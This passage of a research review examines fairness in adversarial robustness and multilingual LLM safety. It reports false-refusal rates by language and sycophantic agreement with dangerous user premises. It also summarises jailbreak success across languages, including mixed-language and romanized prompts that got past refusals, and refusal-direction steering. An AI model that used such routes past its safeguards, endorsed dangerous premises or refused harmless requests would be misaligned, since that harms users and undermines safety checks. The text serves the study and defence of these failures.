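With only 10 copies, randomized smoothing had larger gaps than neural rejection for gender and age. With 1,000 copies, its gaps were smaller for all three groupings, so Richards and colleagues recommend it. But more copies also settle nearly all the doubtful cases, so the system rejects hardly anyone, and the gap between two groups can't be larger than the higher of their rejection rates. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a method catches attacks. The comparison doesn't measure how many attacks each method catches, which Richards and colleagues leave to future work. Using more copies also takes more computation, although the system can process them in parallel.

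Adding recordings from a neglected group would not necessarily solve the problem. Under neural rejection, the number of training recordings from an accent group had almost no correlation with how often the system rejected that group (−0.04). Under randomized smoothing, the correlation was −0.65, so groups with more recordings tended to be rejected less often. Neural rejection also produced a marked gap between accents on AudioMNIST, where every speaker was familiar.

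### Faces and the distance to the boundary

*Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) compared groups by how far their pictures lie from a classifier's decision boundary. A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups' unaltered pictures even when one group's pictures lie closer to the boundary and are therefore easier to attack.

This distance has an exact formula for a linear classifier. A deep network's boundary is too irregular for that, so Nanda and colleagues estimated the distance from above and below. For the upper estimate, an attack alters the picture until the classifier's answer changes, which means the picture has crossed the boundary. The boundary can therefore be no further from the original picture than the altered one is. The lower estimate uses randomized smoothing to calculate a radius within which the answer will, with high probability, stay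 the same. This radius belongs to the smoothed classifier, which combines answers over noisy copies of the picture, so it only approximates the distance for the original network.

They then calculated the share of each group's pictures that the classifier labels correctly and that lie further than a chosen distance from the boundary. One minus this share is the robust error for a budget of that size. Robust error therefore includes both standard and boundary error.

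Nanda and colleagues checked the estimates on 151 groups from five image datasets, counting both image classes and groups of people. They compared each estimate with the exact calculation of whether a group was more or less robust than the rest of its dataset. The attack-based estimates agreed for 125 groups (83 per cent) and randomized smoothing for 101 (67 per cent), while guessing would agree for about half. A difference that appears only in the smoothing estimate therefore deserves some caution.

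The main results on people come from networks trained to predict a person's age group from face photographs in the UTKFace collection. By the smoothing estimate, pictures of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than the rest in every fully trained network, while pictures of Asian people and of children up to 15 were more robust. Other age groups were more robust than the rest in some networks and less robust in others. Nanda and colleagues consider predicting age from a face a flawed task, and use it only to show that such differences exist.

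All these networks had ordinary training, so the audit can't show whether adversarial training would widen or narrow the differences. It does suggest that pretraining is one source of them, before any protective training begins. Networks pretrained on ImageNet already showed differences between groups after one pass through the face data, whereas a network trained from scratch showed almost none at that stage.

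Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Variational Autoencoders across Intersectional Subgroups*, also audited models without adversarial training. These models compress and reconstruct photographs, and the attack is designed to spoil the reconstruction. In a standard model of this type, older women were the most vulnerable of four groups defined by age and gender, and also the smallest group in the data. But women as a whole were less robust than men despite being more numerous, so group size alone doesn't explain the pattern. The test used only 60 pictures per group.

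In *FARMUR*, Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab compared conventional and adversarial training, which these audits did not do. They trained an age classifier on UTKFace both conventionally and with TRADES, then measured the average distance to the decision boundary for each racial group. The variance of this distance between groups was 10.4 times as large after adversarial training. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it was 6.7 times as large.

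These ratios overstate the change because variance is in squared units. A 10.4-fold rise in variance is a 3.2-fold rise in the typical difference between groups. Adversarial training is also meant to increase every group's distance from the boundary. If it multiplied all the distances by 3.2, the variance would rise 10.4-fold even though every group had gained in the same proportion. The variance ratio alone therefore shows that the differences between racial groups grew in absolute terms, but not that some groups gained proportionally less than others.

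### Income predictions for men and women

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested adversarial training on Adult Income, a standard dataset of 45,222 people used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They kept each person's recorded sex out of the models' inputs and used it to compare predictions for men and women. An attacker could slightly alter six numbers in each record, such as age and weekly working hours, but could not change categories such as occupation. They trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier) and a small neural network three times each, with different random splits of the data.

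The main measure was the difference between the shares of men and women that the model predicts to be high earners. In the conventionally trained models, this gap was about 19 points without an attack, and the strongest attack widened it by 4.9 points in the logistic regression and 5.6 in the neural network. After adversarial training, the attack widened it by only 0.7 and 0.6 points, which is 85.7 and 89.5 per cent less. But the gap without an attack hardly changed, at 18.5 and 18.3 points.

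This remaining gap partly reflects a real difference in income. The published rates imply that about 31 per cent of the men in the data and 11 per cent of the women earned more than $50,000, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 20 points. Whether a model should reproduce that difference depends on how people will use its predictions. A gap in positive predictions is also a different measure from the gaps in error or attack success between image classes.

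Adversarial training looks more harmful in earlier work on the same data. In 2021, Korn Sooksatra and Pablo Rivas reported in *Adversarial Training Negatively Affects Fairness* that it could increase unfairness on Adult Income. In *Keynote*, the abstract of a conference talk, Rivas stated more generally that adversarial training lowers fairness scores. Rivas co-wrote both the earlier and the later study, so the apparent conflict isn't between rival groups.

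The two studies used different measures. According to Rivas and Frank, the 2021 study used one based on equalized odds, which compares true-positive and false-positive rates between groups. The true-positive rate is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, and the false-positive rate is the share of other people whom it wrongly predicts to be high earners. The group results that Rivas and Frank published for the logistic regression show how much the choice of measure matters. Rates are in per cent and gaps are in points, with each figure rounded separately.

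| Measure | Men, conventional | Women, conventional | Gap | Men, adversarial | Women, adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted high earners, no attack | 26.2 | 7.3 | 18.9 | 24.9 | 6.4 | 18.5 |
| Predicted high earners, strongest attack | 33.7 | 9.9 | 23.9 | 25.9 | 6.7 | 19.2 |
| True-positive rate, no attack | 61.6 | 49.4 | 12.2 | 57.6 | 40.2 | 17.3 |
| True-positive rate, strongest attack | 49.2 | 35.2 | 14.0 | 54.9 | 38.9 | 16.1 |
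| Correct predictions that the attack flips | 18.9 | 6.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

Without an attack, adversarial training lowered the true-positive rate by about 4 points for men and 9 for women, which widened the gap between them by 5 points. Under attack, it raised the rate for both, but by more for men. Yet without adversarial training, men were three times as likely as women to have a correct prediction flipped, and the training nearly eliminated that difference. A researcher could conclude that adversarial training was fair, unfair or neutral, depending on which row of the table they used.

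The logistic regression's false-positive gap, calculated from the published figures, stayed close to 8 points without an attack. Equalized odds would therefore have worsened there too, in line with the 2021 finding. In the neural network, the true-positive gap without an attack rose only from 8.0 to 8.7 points. Under the strongest attack, the true-positive gap was 0.9 to 3.8 points wider after adversarial training in all six pairs of runs, three for each type of model. The direction was consistent, but the runs used only one dataset and three random splits. The training attack could change each number by at most a third as much as the strongest test attack could, so stronger training might give different gaps.

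### Why closing one gap can reverse another

Rivas and Frank also tried to reduce the gap in positive predictions directly. They combined adversarial training with a fairness budget that limits the squared difference between the average probabilities of a high income that the model gives to men and to women. A budget of 0.015, for example, allows a difference of about 12 percentage points. As they tightened the budget, the gap in positive predictions shrank, but the gap in true-positive rates first closed and then reopened in women's favour.

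Their theorem explains how this can happen. If π is the share of a group that really has a high income, then for that group

positive-prediction rate = π × true-positive rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

A model can predict a high income for the same share of two groups but correctly identify high earners in only one of them. Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group are high earners. The model predicts a high income for 40 men, all of them high earners, and 40 women, all of them low earners. The gap in positive predictions is zero, but the true-positive rate is 80 per cent for men and zero for women. Rivas and Frank prove that when the gap in positive predictions is zero, the true-positive gap can take any value from 100 points in men's favour to 100 points in women's.

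On Adult Income there is also pressure in one direction, because the share of high earners differs between men and women. Subtracting the women's equation from the men's gives

D = π_m T + (1 − π_m) F + (π_m − π_w)(TPR_w − FPR_w)

D is the gap in positive predictions, T the gap in true-positive rates and F the gap in false-positive rates, each calculated as the men's rate minus the women's. TPR_w and FPR_w are the true-positive and false-positive rates for women. The last term is positive, because a larger share of men than women are high earners and the model is more likely to predict a high income for a high-earning woman than for a low-earning one. So if D is zero, at least one of T and F must be negative, which favours women. The model then predicts a high income for a larger share of high-earning women than of high-earning men, or for a larger share of low-earning women than of low-earning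 men.

Rivas and Frank also give the condition for the true-positive gap to reverse. If men start ahead by e points, women end up ahead only when their true-positive rate rises by more than e points relative to the men's. This is simple arithmetic, but it shows which rates a developer has to check. In the logistic regression, men led by 17.3 points before the budget was applied. A budget of 0.015 lowered their rate by 15.8 points and raised the women's by 4.5, a relative shift of 20.3 points that put women 3.0 points ahead. Meanwhile, the gap in positive predictions fell from 18.5 to 9.1 points. In the neural network, the true-positive gap went from 8.7 points in men's favour to 8.7 in women's.

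Most of this change came from identifying fewer high-earning men, and the rest from identifying more high-earning women. The small reversal in the logistic regression is also uncertain, because results varied by more than 4 points between runs, and men still led in one run out of three under the strongest attack. The reversal is much clearer at the tightest budget, 0.005, where women led by 17.9 points in the logistic regression and 21.6 in the neural network without an attack. The gaps in positive predictions fell to 1.3 and 4.1 points, but the logistic regression's balanced accuracy, which weights high and low earners equally, dropped from 74 to 61 per cent, where guessing would score 50.

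## How well refusals hold up across languages and dialects

Most evidence of unequal protection in language models comes from translating the same harmful request into many languages and counting how often a chatbot answers it in each. The results vary widely with the model and the type of request. Some strong models refuse plain requests about equally often in every language tested but show large gaps between languages when someone attacks them.

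### Anthropic's figures for seven languages

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 report on the model's tests and known weaknesses, gives separate results for seven languages. Anthropic sent its models plainly harmful requests and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which Opus 4.6 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave a harmful answer, and the percentage of harmless requests they refused.

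| Language | Harmful answers, Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful answers, Opus 4.6 | False refusals, Sonnet 4.5 | False refusals, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| French | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Russian | 1.96 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Chinese | 2.66 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Korean | 2.91 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.09 |
| Hindi | 2.08 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 1.06 |

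Sonnet 4.5 was safest in English and gave harmful answers about twice as often in Korean. Opus 4.6 was least safe in English, though it still answered fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English. The difference was larger for Opus 4.5, which refused 1.49 per cent of harmless requests in Hindi and 0.22 per cent in English. Opus 4.6 gave its fewest harmful answers and most false refusals in Arabic, so it seems to be more cautious in Arabic rather than worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic also suggests a difference in caution. The card gives no error bars for individual languages, and the largest difference for Opus 4.6 is less than a percentage point.

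These tests were also easy. Anthropic calls them saturated, meaning recent models score too close to perfect to be told apart. It built a harder version with 140,000 prompts, but only in English. Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5 per cent of harmless requests on that version, compared with 0.04 per cent of English ones on the standard test. We therefore can't infer much about harder requests in Hindi from a low refusal rate on the standard Hindi test. All seven languages also have a lot of text online, and they do not include Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, where other researchers have found some of the widest gaps.

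Public figures for later models are less detailed. *Section 8*, an outside summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions minimal differences among the same seven languages but gives no rates for each. Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July) combine the seven languages into overall rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports 3.7 per cent harmful answers and 0.09 per cent false refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, also combines the languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation), Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 5.3 per cent of harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own app, the rates were 0.5 and 0.3 per cent.

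If each language supplied the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1's pooled failure rate of 5.3 per cent could mean the same rate in every language, or 37 per cent in one language and zero in the other six. Nothing suggests a gap that extreme, and Anthropic traces most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs, which points to subject matter more than language. But the pooled rate is about fifteen times the 0.36 per cent that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.6, which leaves more room for a gap between languages than when Anthropic published the breakdown. The tests changed in between, so the higher rate doesn't show that the newer model is less safe.

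### Plain requests in ten languages

In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested older models in a wider range of languages. They gave six models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench (Mazeika et al.) and 520 from AdvBench, an easier set. They used four high-resource languages (English, Spanish, German and Chinese), three medium-resource ones (Arabic, Turkish and Korean) and three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). The table shows the average percentage of unsafe answers for each language group.

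| Model | HarmBench, high-resource | HarmBench, medium-resource | HarmBench, low-resource | AdvBench, high-resource | AdvBench, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.1 | 20.7 | 36.3 | 0.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.8 | 8.8 | 30.2 | 0.1 | 21.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 36.0 | 49.7 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
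| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 21.8 | 40.2 | 3.0 | 25.2 |

The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4, were about equally safe in all three groups. GPT-4o did worst in Bengali, giving 16 unsafe answers out of 200, compared with 8 in English, a difference that could be due to chance. The four open-weight models did 22 to 39 points worse on HarmBench in the low-resource languages. On AdvBench, Qwen 2.5 14B gave no unsafe answers in English but answered 45 per cent of the same requests in Swahili.

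Larger models didn't reliably have smaller gaps. The HarmBench gap between high- and low-resource languages shrank from 39 points in the 8B version of Llama to 29 in the 70B version. In Qwen it grew from 22 points in the 7B version to 26 in the 14B version, because the larger model improved more in the languages where it was already safer. In Swahili, 39.5 per cent of the larger Qwen model's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.0 per cent of the smaller model's.

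That last result may be due to how the answers were scored. Atil and colleagues count only unsafe answers and set aside invalid ones, such as replies that miss the point. A model with poor Swahili can look safe because it fails to produce anything useful, while a more capable model can look less safe because it understands the request. Across the six models, though, languages with higher general accuracy tended to have fewer unsafe answers (a rank correlation of −0.70).

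### The same languages under attack

Atil and colleagues then repeated the test with two published jailbreak methods, and the safety ranking of the languages partly reversed. Averaged over the models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe under one of the methods. Telugu was the third least safe for plain requests but the safest under both methods. The researchers suggest that models process unusual prompts better in languages they handle well, but are not equally well trained to refuse them.

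The average over six models hides a different pattern in the stronger ones. Qwen 2.5 7B fits the reversal, as the method that was more effective overall got unsafe answers from it for 99 per cent of HarmBench requests in English and 58 per cent in Telugu. The same method succeeded against GPT-4o for 15 per cent of requests in English, 38.5 per cent in Telugu and 82 per cent in Bengali. Llama 3.1 70B also gave unsafe answers more often in all three low-resource languages (82 to 88 per cent) than in English (47.5 per cent).

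The contrast is clearest for Sonnet 4, whose unsafe rate on plain HarmBench requests was 6 per cent in both English and Swahili. Under this attack, the rate was zero in English and 47.5 per cent in Swahili. Testing only plain requests would have shown no gap between the two languages, just as a weak attack on an image classifier can make its classes look more evenly protected than they are. The amount of training text in each language doesn't explain the pattern, since Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to 45 per cent of requests in Chinese and only 13 per cent in Bengali.

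### Whether the gap has narrowed

The early results were much worse. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 finding by Yong, Menghini and Bach that translated harmful requests succeeded against GPT-4 79 per cent of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15 per cent in high-resource ones. In 2024, Deng and colleagues found harmful content about three times as likely in low-resource languages.

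Two years after Yong and colleagues' study, Atil and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same benchmark, AdvBench, in ten languages and found an unsafe rate below 1 per cent in each. The two studies covered different low-resource languages, so the fall in the unsafe rate may look larger than it was. Even so, for plain requests in the languages tested, the gap between languages has become small in the strongest models with published figures by language.

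There is no such evidence for attacks. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 still had gaps of 67 and 47.5 points between English and their worst language, and both are now well behind the best models. Newer models may have closed those gaps, but we can't tell from a pooled rate for plain requests.

### A defence that helps some languages more

Atil and colleagues also tried two simple defences. One, self-verification, adds instructions for the model to check whether its own answer is safe. It worked best on GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and the larger Llama model. Against the attack just described, it almost closed the gap between languages for Sonnet 4. The model's unsafe rate in Swahili fell from 47.5 per cent to zero, and no language had more than one unsafe answer in 200.

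For GPT-4o under the same attack, self-verification cut the rate of unsafe answers from 15 to 0.5 per cent in English and from 82 to 25 per cent in Bengali. The gap between the languages fell from 67 percentage points to 24.5, so protection became more equal in absolute terms. It became less equal in relative terms, because an unsafe answer went from being about five times as likely in Bengali as in English to about fifty times as likely.

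Self-verification sometimes made weaker models less safe. On plain HarmBench requests, it raised Qwen 2.5 7B's unsafe rate in English from 11.5 to 27.5 per cent, while cutting it in Swahili from 17 to 3 per cent. Across all models and prompts, languages that were less safe before self-verification mostly remained less safe afterwards (a correlation of 0.88). Both prompt sets contain only harmful requests, so these results don't measure how many harmless ones the defence would have blocked.

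The other defence was a small guard classifier that screens answers. Atil and colleagues trained it only on answers by Qwen 2.5 7B to plain requests, and it transferred well to answers produced under attack. It did worse on other models' answers to plain requests. One of the best versions caught 89 per cent of the unsafe or invalid answers, but 45 per cent of the answers it flagged were fine. The languages with the best and worst results changed from one version to another, so no single group consistently fared worst.

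### Agreement with a dangerous premise

Refusal tests measure whether a model will carry out a harmful request. They miss cases where a user states a dangerous opinion and the model endorses it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in 38 languages on 33 topics. They class four of these topics as safety-critical, including illegal activities and substance use.

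They didn't let the models write anything, because a weak answer in Khmer might reflect poor grammar rather than poor judgement. Each prompt x came with two fixed replies, one agreeing with the user and one disagreeing or refusing. For each reply y, made up of N tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), they calculated

S(x, y) = (1/N) × Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

A reply's score is the average log-probability that the model gives to each of its tokens, so a longer reply isn't penalised for its length. The model counts as sycophantic on a prompt if the agreeing reply has the higher score. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the model was sycophantic, and how many percentage points higher this was in the five least-covered languages, which include Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in the 19 high-resource ones.

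| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Least-covered | Gap, safety-critical topics | Gap, neutral topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1 | 31.5 | 35.2 | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3 | 42.5 | 45.2 | 19.8 | 18.2 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3 | 46.6 | 55.3 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 28.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0 | 26.9 | 39.2 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5 | 19.5 | 56.8 | 40.9 | 34.6 |

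All six models preferred the agreeing reply more often in the least-covered languages. The gap was about as large on dangerous topics as on neutral ones, so safety training did not carry over any better on the topics where it was most needed. On dangerous topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao, several models preferred the agreeing reply more than 70 per cent of the time.

Shah and colleagues describe the models as actively colluding with the user, which seems too strong. A model that couldn't read Khmer and chose between the two replies at random would score 50 per cent, and four of the six models scored between 45 and 57 per cent in the least-covered languages. Much of the increase could therefore come from models failing to understand the prompt. The rates above 70 per cent need another explanation, which might be a real preference for agreement or some feature of the fixed replies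 that makes one easier to predict. Preferring one of two prepared replies is also quite different from writing a reply, as a chatbot would.

The results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M are more encouraging. Both models cover many of the low-resource languages in the test, and neither was noticeably more sycophantic in those languages than in high-resource ones. But Sarvam-M, which focuses on Indian languages, had the largest gap of all in languages it doesn't cover. Good coverage seems able to protect a language with relatively little text, but the protection doesn't extend to languages the developer left out. All six models are small, so the study doesn't show whether the strongest models behave the same way.

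### Mixed languages, local harms and dialects

Lemofouet and colleagues searched about 1,500 records and selected 50 studies of safety in low-resource and multilingual settings. Most of these suggest that protection is weaker outside high-resource languages, but in some findings it does not simply increase with the amount of text available in a language. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often in Polish than in English, although Polish has a good deal of text. Across 12 South Asian languages, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found that a strict output format increased the number of refusals without preventing jailbreaks.

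The review also misreports Atil and colleagues, citing them as finding that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks. They reported that these languages were less vulnerable on average, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B were more vulnerable in them under one of the two attacks.

Many people mix languages within a sentence, which tests in one language at a time don't cover. Song and colleagues found that mixed-language prompts got past GPT-3.5's safeguards in 67 per cent of cases and GPT-4's in 40 per cent. These results come from attacks on old models, but Lemofouet and colleagues point out that mixing languages is ordinary speech in much of Africa. Those speakers would be exposed if a safeguard couldn't process mixed language, but treating it as suspicious would burden them too.

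Translated English prompts also miss dangers specific to a place. Inuwa-Dutse tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in Hausa and found that it presented toxic local products as safe for people. English test sets are unlikely to include those products, and a user who asks about them isn't trying to get around a refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues found fewer safety tests for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions.

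These studies cover dialects even less. Anthropic and Atil et al. each report one figure for English and one for Arabic, although both languages have many varieties, so the English figures can't show whether refusals hold up in African American English. The review's search terms covered low-resource languages and language mixing but not dialects, so its 50 studies don't show how much work on dialects exists.

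Singlish is the English variety that the review does cover. Lemofouet and colleagues report that the training in *Safe at the Margins* cut toxic output in Singlish by 99 per cent. They also report that LionGuard 2, a guard classifier that Tan and colleagues trained partly on Singlish, outperformed commercial moderation tools across 17 test sets. Neither result compares how often a chatbot answers the same harmful request in Singlish and in standard English. A sound comparison for either Singlish or African American English would need the same requests in that variety and in standard English, worded by people who use each.

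## Why a refusal learned in English may not trigger in another language

A language model processes requests in Swahili and English with the same network, and in the models that researchers have examined internally, much the same signal leads to a refusal in either language. But a request has to produce that signal first, and it can fail to at several points.

### From a request to a refusal

A model first splits text into tokens, using a fixed list of words and word fragments. Strings that are common in the training text are more likely to be on the list, so an English word is often a single token, while a Yoruba word may break into several pieces that mean little on their own. Lemofouet and colleagues count this fragmentation among the causes of weaker safety in low-resource languages, as does *LSR* (2026), Godwin Faruna's safety benchmark for West African languages.

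*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) provides some evidence that the written form of a request affects whether a model refuses it. The study tested three open models on 385 harmful requests translated into 18 languages. Aya Expanse 8B failed to refuse 14 per cent of the requests in ordinary Korean, but 98 per cent of the same Korean sentences in Latin letters. For Llama 3.1 8B in Hindi, the figures were 15 and 99 per cent. Since the words were the same, the difference comes from how the models process the spelling. The way they split text into tokens may not be the only cause, because models have also been trained on far less Korean in Latin letters. The figures count every reply that isn't a refusal, including confused ones.

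Next, the network turns the tokens into activations, the lists of numbers that represent the request inside the model. If the model has learned little of the language, the activations may capture the meaning poorly. They may also capture the meaning well enough but represent its harmfulness too weakly to cause a refusal, or not at all. All of these failures can produce the same harmful answer, so researchers have to read the activations to tell them apart. That requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models, mostly small ones, and may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

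### The refusal direction

The activations at one layer of the network are several thousand numbers, which together mark a point in a space with that many dimensions. To find a refusal direction, researchers usually average the activations for many harmful requests, do the same for many harmless ones, and draw an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this direction affects behaviour, since pushing the activations along it can make a model refuse even harmless requests.

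The projection of a request onto the direction measures how far along the arrow the request lies:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here h(x) is the list of activations for request x, and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In a simplified picture, the model refuses when the score s(x) exceeds a threshold. The invented scores below show two ways a language can lose protection when the threshold is 5.

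| Language | Typical harmful request | Typical harmless request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | Refuses the harmful request |
| B | 4 | −2 | Answers both, although the scores are 6 apart |
| C | 1 | 0 | Answers both, and the scores are almost the same |

In language B, a researcher could easily sort harmful requests from harmless ones by their scores. The model still answers both, because even the harmful requests score below 5. In language C, the model hardly distinguishes the two.

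### A shared direction with too little signal

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed refusal directions in 14 languages and found them roughly parallel. When they pushed Gemma 2 9B along the English direction, it stopped answering harmful requests in most of the other languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, the one language in which the models had mostly failed to refuse. The share of harmful Yoruba requests answered fell from 58 to 28 per cent. They concluded that languages with reliable refusals share one direction, but cautioned that this may not hold for languages with very little training text.

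*Minionese* seems to contradict this. Ifebi and colleagues sorted their languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available, and found that requests in the lower tiers project too weakly onto the English refusal direction. Along the main direction, harmful and harmless requests in English were 9.7 units apart in Qwen 2.5 7B and 2.8 in Llama. The average gap over the other languages was 5.3 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. In the lowest tier, which includes Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní, the gap was close to zero in all three models. They conclude that the refusal mechanism is intact but the request never triggers it.

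Both findings can be true because the refusal direction can be the same in two languages while requests in one of them score much lower along it. Wang and colleagues compared the refusal directions across languages and tested what happens when a researcher supplies the refusal signal. Ifebi and colleagues measured how much of that signal the request produces by itself.

Wang and colleagues found that the activations of harmful requests the models answered lay between those of refused requests and harmless ones. When they shifted the activations of the answered harmful requests towards those of the refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them. Their method may also make the languages look more alike than they are. Before computing each language's refusal direction, they dropped harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse, so the parallel directions describe the requests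 it tended to refuse better than those it didn't.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested the explanation more directly. They computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in 23 languages. On average, the three models they tested refused 87.9 per cent of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9 per cent in low-resource ones. Yet in most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Scores in low-resource languages were lower overall, as in language B. Pushing Qwen along the direction restored many of the missing refusals, but it took a stronger push than in high-resource languages. Some requests still got through, so the mechanism isn't always as intact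 as Ifebi and colleagues suggest.

The two studies disagree about the languages with the least text. Ifebi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. These worked well in the first three tiers, but for Yoruba and Zulu their accuracy was close to chance in the later layers. Aziz and colleagues found scores far above chance in every low-resource language, including Yoruba. They measured an earlier part of the network, which may explain some of the difference. Their task was also easier, because their harmless requests were ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset and may have differed from the harmful ones in subject and style. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless version of the same sentence, so their classifiers had to detect the harm itself. Yoruba may therefore be closer to language C than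 Aziz and colleagues' results suggest.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) extended the Wang test to three more languages on one model, Qwen 2.5 14B. Pushing the model along the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests it did not refuse from about 25 to 1 per cent in Belarusian, but only from 88 to 41 per cent in Bashkir and from 92 to 43 per cent in Tajik. At the layer where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to it, though the two aligned better in later layers. Ivanova concludes that languages share a refusal direction to varying degrees, and that directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik have no reliable effect in any language. The second claim is too strong, because the published figures show that the Tajik direction had a large effect on refusals in Belarusian.

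In *Minionese*, Ifebi and colleagues report that the activation pattern marking harm in English is 40 to 65 degrees from those in other high-resource languages and almost 90 degrees from those in the lowest-resource tier, which is harder to reconcile with parallel directions. But they took these patterns from the trained classifiers, while Wang and colleagues compared averages. With a few hundred requests and several thousand dimensions, many classifiers can separate the same data equally well, so two can point in quite different directions even when the averages line up. Some of the 40 to 65 degrees may come from this variation between classifiers rather than a real difference between languages.

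### More than one kind of refusal

Models refuse for reasons other than harm, for instance because a request is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them clearly different, with typical angles of 53 to 66 degrees between them. Yet pushing Gemma 2 9B strongly along any of them made it refuse more than nine in ten prompts, whether harmful or harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals, with one direction producing warnings about illegality and another producing short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues traced the common effect to a core of features that all the kinds of refusal share, with more specialised features around it.

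They compared types of request rather than languages, so their result doesn't contradict a direction shared across languages. But it does mean that a single score is a simplification, and that a language could keep one kind of refusal and lose another. Ifebi and colleagues found a hint of this when they fitted five refusal directions to English. The first also separated harmful from harmless requests in many other languages. The other four did little on average outside English, and some worked in reverse. English speakers may therefore be protected by several signals, and speakers of other languages by only one.

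### Pretraining, safety data and reward models

A weak signal could come from too little text in the language during pretraining, too little safety training in it, or a reward model (which scores answers during RLHF) that can't assess text in that language. In 2024, Shen and colleagues tried to separate these causes. As the first section described, Llama 2's gap between high- and low-resource languages appeared only in the chat version. The researchers then trained the base model on safety data translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, with equal amounts in each. The table gives harmful answers as a percentage of relevant ones.

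| Training | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Safety examples in all ten languages | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| The same examples, then RLHF | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Extra multilingual pretraining, then the same examples | 55.0 | 68.2 | 13.2 |

Equal amounts of safety data helped the high-resource languages twice as much as the low-resource ones. Training on a low-resource language alone brought no real improvement even in that language. Shen and colleagues concluded that pretraining is the bottleneck, because safety training can only build on what the model has already learned of a language. On this view, pretraining determines the size of the gap that appears during fine-tuning.

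The experiment supports that view less firmly than it seems to. A translation program produced the training data, and its output was probably worse in languages such as Kamba and Igbo, so the data may have been of lower quality in those languages even though the amounts were equal. The last row shows the most direct test of pretraining, which used a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. Harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both groups of languages, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points.

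The reward model was clearly a weak point. It picked the better of two answers 63.3 per cent of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4 per cent in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. RLHF then rewards safe and harmful answers in low-resource languages almost at random. But the reward model wasn't good in any language, and RLHF undid part of the earlier gain in both groups, so we can't tell how much of the gap a competent reward model would close. Poor reward models also can't be the whole explanation, because the gap had already opened during training on examples, which doesn't use a reward model.

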